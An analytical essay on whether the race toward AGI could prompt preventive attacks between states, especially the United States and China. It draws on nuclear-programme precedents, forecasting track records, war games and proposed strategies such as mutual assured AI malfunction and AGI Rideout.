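Cotton-Barratt argues that the incentive to attack can arise before the technology does, but it is hard to know when the technology will arrive. Chinese leaders might think, for example, that the United States will gain the ability to destroy their missiles between 2028 and 2032, with each year equally likely. If they waited until the start of 2031, there would be a 60 per cent chance that they were already too late. To be certain of acting in time, they would have to act in 2027, when there might be no visible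 sign of the new capability.

Outside observers would find such an attack very hard to predict. They would need to know which capability the attacking state's leaders feared most, when those leaders expected it and how much risk of acting too late they would accept. Rapid change also makes honest mistakes more likely, since leaders may not understand the latest technology, let alone what is due within a year.

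Cotton-Barratt thinks a persistent slowdown in AI would help, although it is hard to find a policy that would achieve one. He is more wary of temporary pauses, because progress afterwards could be more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. In the bargaining example, a pause might stop the slow path for two years. If the rising state then made up all the lost ground in the third year, the declining state's chance of winning would fall by 0.12 in that year alone, and it would attack. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a shared understanding of the danger.

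AI might eventually make agreements easier, for instance by inspecting a rival's weapons without revealing the rival's other secrets. But Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to rise before such tools are good enough for governments to trust. He therefore wants developers to speed up work on these tools in particular.

### Could takeoff be too fast for anyone to react?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether China would sabotage or attack American AI projects to stop the United States from being the only country with superintelligence. If takeoff is too fast, China may not notice it in time to respond. If it is too slow, China may stay close enough behind that the United States never gains a decisive advantage, so there is nothing to prevent. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China both a reason to act and the time to do so.

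Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The same figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, and small changes in each would change the result a good deal.

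An intermediate-speed takeoff has some advantages over a faster one. China could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. But it would still be hard to predict when China would start. Delaney points out that there is no clear line at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Even AI that improves itself would probably do so gradually, and the United States could keep adding computing power in small steps without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene.

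*AI and the Probability of Conflict* concludes that a fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because the weaker state could do little to stop it. That may be true once takeoff has begun, but it ignores the period before. A government that expects takeoff to be too fast to detect has a reason to act on earlier and weaker signs, such as a very large new data centre. A very fast takeoff is likely to pass without an attack only if rivals don't see it or expect it. This is possible, since Delaney notes that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. But such doubt could disappear quickly.

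### Kreps and Brundage on speed

In the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether fast or slow AI development is more dangerous. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states do not know what their rivals can do and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, if AI developed quickly and rivals could see the progress, they would have less time to misjudge each other.

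Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself causes crises. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, hold talks and agree on ways to avoid accidents. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike with incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than leaders can intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash.

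The early Cold War supports both. Seventeen years of uncertainty produced several crises, as Kreps says. But the two superpowers learned from those crises, and they set up a hotline between their leaders only after the Cuban missile crisis. If AI brought about a similar change in two years, there might be fewer crises, but there would be much less time to learn from the first.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they focus on different periods. Kreps worries mainly about the wait for AGI, and Brundage about how fast things change as it approaches. The worst case for both would be a long wait, full of rumours and secret programmes, followed by a sudden takeoff. Kreps's remedy of racing to shorten the wait could make the takeoff more sudden, which may bring on the danger Brundage describes.

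They also expected very different dates. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, arriving between 2040 and 2055. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The benefit of speeding up depends on which date is right. Cutting the wait by a quarter removes five years of uncertainty if AGI is 20 years away, but only one if it is four years away. The shorter timeline also leaves governments less time to build the transparency that Kreps's argument requires. Kreps could fairly reply that AI short of AGI is already making rivals uncertain.

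### Would transparency make a fast race safer?

Kreps favours monitoring as well as speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can observe each other's test results, the scale of their training runs and other signs of progress. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. These methods could reveal a large project but not necessarily its purpose.

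Kreps admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stayed secretive. The volume's editors think the dispute with Brundage depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Brundage's evidence suggests that competition at least makes companies less careful. In 2025, outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

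Openness has improved somewhat since then. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's work. But METR and Anthropic are both American, so Chinese officials can read the conclusions without being able to check them. They may not find them reassuring either, because Patel cites the assessment as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress dramatically.

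Transparency can alarm a rival as well as calm it. In the bargaining example, a state that puts the chance of the fast path at 40 per cent attacks. If it could find out which path it was on, it would attack only when the path was fast, so transparency would cut the risk of war from 100 to 40 per cent. But a state that put the chance at 20 per cent would not attack without transparency, so for that state the same knowledge would raise the risk from zero to 20 per cent. Kreps's proposal therefore works best if rivals currently overestimate each other's progress. It might still help in other cases, because observation could make agreed limits possible.

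Kreps also hopes that AGI, once it arrived, would help leaders avoid misunderstandings. For example, it could trace the domestic consequences of a blockade or estimate how likely a conflict was to escalate through proxies. She imagines governments and companies running separate simulations that share some methods, so that rivals at least start from similar forecasts.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if something else happened first, as a remaining challenge. A leader considering a blockade needs this kind of forecast, but it is hard to check because if the leader decides against the blockade, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Still, AI forecasting has become useful before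 full AGI, so governments may be able to get some of the benefits Kreps expects without racing to AGI.

### How well have people predicted AI progress?

Most forecasts underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

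Mathematics produced the largest surprises. In 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

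Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Most of the other median forecasts were also fairly close, but forecasters underestimated AI by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. That error matters to anyone trying to protect a nuclear command network. Accurate one-year forecasts are also little help in designing submarines, which take much longer than a year to develop.

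Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. A foreign government that had planned around AI 2027 would have been too alarmed, but closer to the truth than one that relied on superforecasters.

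Even a well-reasoned forecast can be wrong by decades. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount AGI might need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was right about much of what would drive AI progress, but that her central estimate, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible. Most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

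Experts still disagreed widely in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a discussion between the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AI would improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for AI automating all work was 2040, the earliest date in the window Kreps assumed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

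That disagreement could decide whether a state goes to war. Suppose the declining state in the example must either attack now or wait two years, and believes that such rapid progress would cut its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2. Holding the whole good for those two years would give it 0.95 more than war would. The loss of power would reduce its payoff by 3.24 at today's value, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of rapid progress is above about 29 per cent. It would therefore wait if it believed Erdil and attack if it believed Kokotajlo. A real government would also have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation, which could matter more than either estimate.

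Opinions can change faster than technology. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. If leaders in Beijing or Moscow changed their minds as quickly, they could have a motive to attack within a few months, even if no new weapon had entered service. Foreign governments might have no warning unless their spies learned what the leaders now believed.

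Planners must predict how quickly armed forces will use AI as well as what it can do. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities but correctly expected it to have little effect on economic growth and employment by late 2026. Armed forces might be just as slow to adopt it as the wider economy. But a rival cannot rely on this, because a military program for finding missile launchers needs only a few users, whereas AI has to change the work of millions of people before it affects national statistics.

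## Do states attack over weapons that do not yet exist?

Governments have often considered attacking a rival to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, but they have seldom done it. These cases are the closest precedent for an attack over AI, because the attacker feared a weapon that its target had not yet built. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb would work and roughly what it would do, while nobody knows this about most of the AI capabilities that rivals fear.

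### The Soviet Union, 1945–54

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. They feared that a Soviet Union with its own bomb would be bolder in Europe and could eventually destroy American cities. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if America were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Russell's statements varied, but he mostly wanted the West to threaten war so that Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy.

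In mid-1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely build its first atomic bomb in 1953. It tested one that August, so a preventive attack planned for 1952 would have come three years too late.

An earlier attack would probably not have worked either. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the bombing to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe.

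Calls for an attack grew louder after the Soviet test, while the Soviet arsenal was still small. NSC-68, a secret 1950 review of American strategy, predicted that Moscow would have about 200 bombs by 1954. It rejected preventive war anyway, partly because an attack might not end the conflict and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether his duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he decided against it. He also asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined and starving Soviet Union after winning. By the end of 1954, official policy ruled out preventive war.

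### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would make Beijing more aggressive and help it dominate Asia. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes, sabotage and commandos from Taiwan.

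Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded that attacking China's nuclear programme was not worth the risk. He thought that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power, that China would use it cautiously, and that an attack might only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

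China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. Two months earlier, American intelligence analysts had thought a test before the end of the year unlikely. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so bombing the plants they considered most important might not have prevented the test. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme as a sign that fear of a rising rival can lead governments to consider extreme measures. It did in this case, but the United States did not attack, largely because officials judged that a Chinese bomb would change less than Kennedy had thought.

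### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would use a nuclear weapon against Israeli cities, and Israeli officials thought Iraq might have one within a few years. Many foreign experts thought it would take longer, because French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed Iraq diverting material from the French-built reactor.

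Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started up, which Israel expected within months. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel acted well before it expected an Iraqi bomb. Israel also faced little risk of serious retaliation, because Iraq was at war with Iran.

The raid destroyed the reactor but may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. In her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and found that the programme had been drifting before the raid, and that afterwards Saddam put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

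In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria had nearly finished building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. It asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were sure the site was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush preferred diplomacy. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own on 6 September and did not publicly admit doing so until 2018. Its silence let President Bashar al-Assad deny that Syria had lost a reactor, which made it easier for him not to retaliate.

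The United States and Israel had much the same evidence about al-Kibar and reached different decisions. Israel was closer to Syria, had fought it several times and had more to lose if the reactor produced a bomb. The site was also a single building that a few aircraft could destroy in one night.

### Iran since 2025

Israel and the United States tried to slow Iran's nuclear programme for years before they bombed it. Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, and assassins killed several of its scientists. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond the limits. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

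Iran had a stockpile of uranium, but governments disagreed about how close it was to having a bomb. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build one within a year, or even a few months. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. An attack had become less risky because in 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had counted on to deter Israel. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 very large bombs on buried enrichment plants that Israel could not destroy by itself. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

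An early American intelligence assessment found that the strikes had delayed the programme by only months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors could not establish where the enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much larger war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. This time the attackers also aimed to destroy Iran's missiles and change its government, so the 2026 war is a less clear case of an attack over a weapon that did not exist. It still shows how an attack that only delays a programme can lead to another attack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles also hit some of Amazon's data centres.

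### Which programmes do states attack?

Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In other cases, the threat of nuclear or conventional retaliation has restrained attackers. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul, and Washington negotiated instead. In 1969, after fighting on their shared border, Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear sites. China already had a few nuclear bombs, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

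*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either when they had already fought that country, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. This suggests that governments care a good deal about who is getting a weapon, as well as about the weapon itself.

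From the American point of view, China meets all three conditions. The two countries fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests often clash. But Fuhrmann and Kreps left out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so their results cannot show how much a Chinese or American arsenal would discourage an attack. They also counted attacks that governments seriously considered together with attacks they carried out, which gave them more cases but makes the results less useful for predicting when a government will actually attack.

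Pre-emptive wars are rare as well. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged only three, about 4 per cent, to be pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter thinks one reason is that a state that strikes first may lose the political support of its allies and its own public.

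Reiter's finding is reassuring about crises in which each side fears the other is about to attack. It is less informative about preventive war, which does not depend on that fear. Also, almost all of the 67 wars were between states that could not have destroyed each other within an hour, so waiting too long was usually less dangerous than it would be in a nuclear crisis.

### Evidence from war games

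No state has yet faced a rival with AI that could disarm it, so researchers have asked people to play leaders facing a similar threat. The largest such study is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. Its 580 players worked in small groups, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. To compare the effects, the researchers told some groups that they had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command network, some that their own network was vulnerable to such a weapon, some both, and some neither.

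Players who feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Some instead wanted to let field commanders launch without further orders, or to automate the decision. The researchers found that players who had the cyber weapon were more dangerous. These players were often too confident that it would work, which encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

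This result fits the history of nuclear programmes fairly well. Frightened states have usually looked for responses short of war, as the Soviet Union did when it faced American missile defence. The result also suggests that hype may be most dangerous when it persuades the state that owns a new weapon.

But a game is weak evidence about rare events. If 30 groups played one version and none used nuclear weapons, the true chance of nuclear use could still be as high as 10 per cent. Players also know nobody will die. The cyber weapon in the game already existed, so the players were not deciding whether to attack before a rival could build one.

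RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a newer game in which the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI. Researchers use it to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND published its first observations in April 2026 and described them as hypotheses from early plays of the game. Researchers can use them to identify what might lead to an attack, but not to estimate how likely one is.

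In an earlier RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Some possible responses might have helped American AI but made a crisis more dangerous. How seriously participants considered them depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. The exercise did not establish what that gain would be, and real officials would not know either.

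### When might a state attack over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash combine the theory and the history in the fullest study of preventive war over AI, which they later revised as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They use four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

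The same variables help to explain the nuclear cases. In 1964 American officials decided that the Chinese bomb would shift power only a little and that an attack might not work. In 1981 Israel expected a hostile neighbour's reactor to cause a large shift in power, and it could destroy the reactor with little harm to itself. In 1949 the United States expected a large shift and a long conflict with Moscow, but it had no way to solve the problem by attacking without consequences it was unwilling to accept.

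An attack over AGI would be most likely if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption by economies and armed forces would make an attack less likely. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might gamble on war if they expect an irreversible loss of power that will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

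Leaders would have to hold all of these beliefs at once, which helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war is unlikely. If the chance of leaders holding each of three such beliefs were 30 per cent, and the chances were independent, the chance of their holding all three would be under 3 per cent. The beliefs are probably not independent, since a government frightened enough to expect domination may also persuade itself that a limited attack would stay limited. Even a 3 per cent chance of war between nuclear powers would be a serious risk.

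Burdette and Demelash consider three ways preventive pressure could lead to war, and think war to preserve an AGI monopoly is likelier than war to prevent one. The monopolist's greater strength may not be the only reason. A state that already has AGI also knows what it has, while a state trying to stop a rival has to guess, and AGI might give its owner better ways to attack. In the closest historical case, however, the United States did not attack during its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, even though it expected to lose that monopoly. It had too few bombs for an attack to look decisive, so a state with an AGI monopoly could be more tempted to attack if AGI gave it more effective weapons.

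Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes from this work that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet seems a poor solution, because leaders who found out suddenly might have less time to find a peaceful response.

Attacking a rival's AI is already a subject of American policy debate. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on competition with China over AGI (CNAS, 2026). According to TechRadar, Stokes considers what the United States could do if China were ahead, including sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the last and most dangerous option, missile strikes. TechRadar's headline, that Stokes wants to bomb Chinese data centres, goes further than the passages the article quotes. Stokes also discusses possible cooperation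 with China, and notes that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang want to use the motive for preventive attack to keep the peace. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the AI. If it keeps control, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and if every state knows this, none should dare to try for dominance. The three authors call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

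Sabotage could escalate from covert operations that spoil the training of an AI model to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep the arrangement stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. They regard MAIM as both a description of the present situation and a proposal. They would combine it with export controls that keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and with investment in domestic chip production.

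The threat of sabotage deters a project only if the sabotage is quite likely to work. Suppose a project costs 10, has an even chance of success, and would be worth 100 to the state if it succeeded. Without sabotage, the average gain is 40. If rivals have an even chance of stopping the project, the average gain falls to 15, so the state should still go ahead. The project stops being worthwhile only when sabotage is at least 80 per cent likely to succeed, unless the state also fears that the dispute will lead to war.

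Several RAND researchers doubt that the threat would be believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block their attack. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotaging a project is relatively easy. They have a point, since an attacker may not need to destroy hundreds of sites to ruin one training run, but doing so might gain only a few months. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck its airfields, although Ukraine was already at war.

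Deciding when to act is also hard. Mazarr, like Delaney, sees no clear threshold, because he expects superintelligence to come from many small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain beforehand what they would not tolerate. But Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a precise red line may encourage a rival to go right up to it. A vague one may keep the rival further away, but makes a misunderstanding more likely.

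Poor intelligence makes this worse. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that spies detect 90 per cent of real bids but raise an alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. About 68 per cent of their alarms will then be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not a bid for dominance.

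Access to data centres would reduce these errors. Delaney thinks China could probably follow American progress even without it, because American AI projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. Without access, the United States would have to judge China's more centrally controlled programme from outside.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. In an earlier commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Supporters could reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone names it, and that states would be safer if they agreed on rules for it. But Mazarr sees little sign that the United States or China is now thinking in these terms. If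 he is right, announcing such a doctrine could create some of the danger it is meant to control.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI programme. Denial means making the attack unlikely to work by hiding or strengthening data centres, defending networks, and keeping spare capacity so that no single loss is crippling. Punishment means threatening to harm the attacker so much that the attack would not be worthwhile. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about what the AI is for.

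Denial has to protect chips, power lines, software and people, because an attacker can choose among them. It also works badly against very cheap attacks. If success would be worth 100 times what a cyberattack costs, the attack is worth trying at any chance of success above 1 per cent. But denial does not depend on promises, and spare data centres do little to threaten anyone.

The threat of punishment should work best against large attacks, because nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously and the attacker would risk war with a nuclear power. A small, deniable act of sabotage is harder to deter, and the victim may not think it worth a dangerous response. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI may not help either, since a state losing the race might accept the loss of its weaker AI programme to cripple a stronger one. Mueller therefore thinks the ability to identify attackers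 is valuable under any strategy.

Reassurance can conflict with denial. A state might leave its data centres vulnerable so that its rival knows it could stop a dangerous project, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but it could not then protect them as fully as possible. Mueller prefers measures that serve one purpose without harming another. He also recommends that the United States and China discuss the AI risks they share, though he expects reassurance to be difficult while they distrust each other so much.

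Agreements may also become harder to keep as AGI approaches. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states deciding whether to restrain their AI programmes when neither can directly see whether the other complies. Restraint depends on being able to catch and punish cheating. If a state gains 10 from cheating and loses 2 a year from punishment, the punishment deters it only if AGI is more than five years away. The researchers recommend that governments first learn to monitor their own AI companies, since a state that does not know what its companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is holding back.

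### Riding out the transition

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy that relies mainly on denial. The name comes from nuclear planning, where a force that could ride out an attack did not have to fire at the first warning. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the strategy's goal to the change between the 1950s and the late 1960s. American and Soviet leaders at first feared a disarming surprise attack, but became calmer once their forces were likely to survive one.

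Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller compare the race to taking a boat through unmapped rapids, where staying afloat matters more than speed. Frelinger says that "time is an asset", because a government that can survive a mistake doesn't have to treat every decision as its last chance. Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes.

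Both proposals are less provocative than MAIM and do not depend on spotting the exact moment when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. But duplicating data centres and tightening security would slow American companies, and Mueller expects companies to resist if they are not convinced of the danger. Better protection for American AI could also alarm China, which might fear losing its last chance to prevent an American monopoly. China would then have a reason to attack before the protection was finished, much as Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor could start. This risk is probably smaller for the United States than it was for Iraq, because American AI is already spread across many companies and sites and would be difficult to cripple with one attack.
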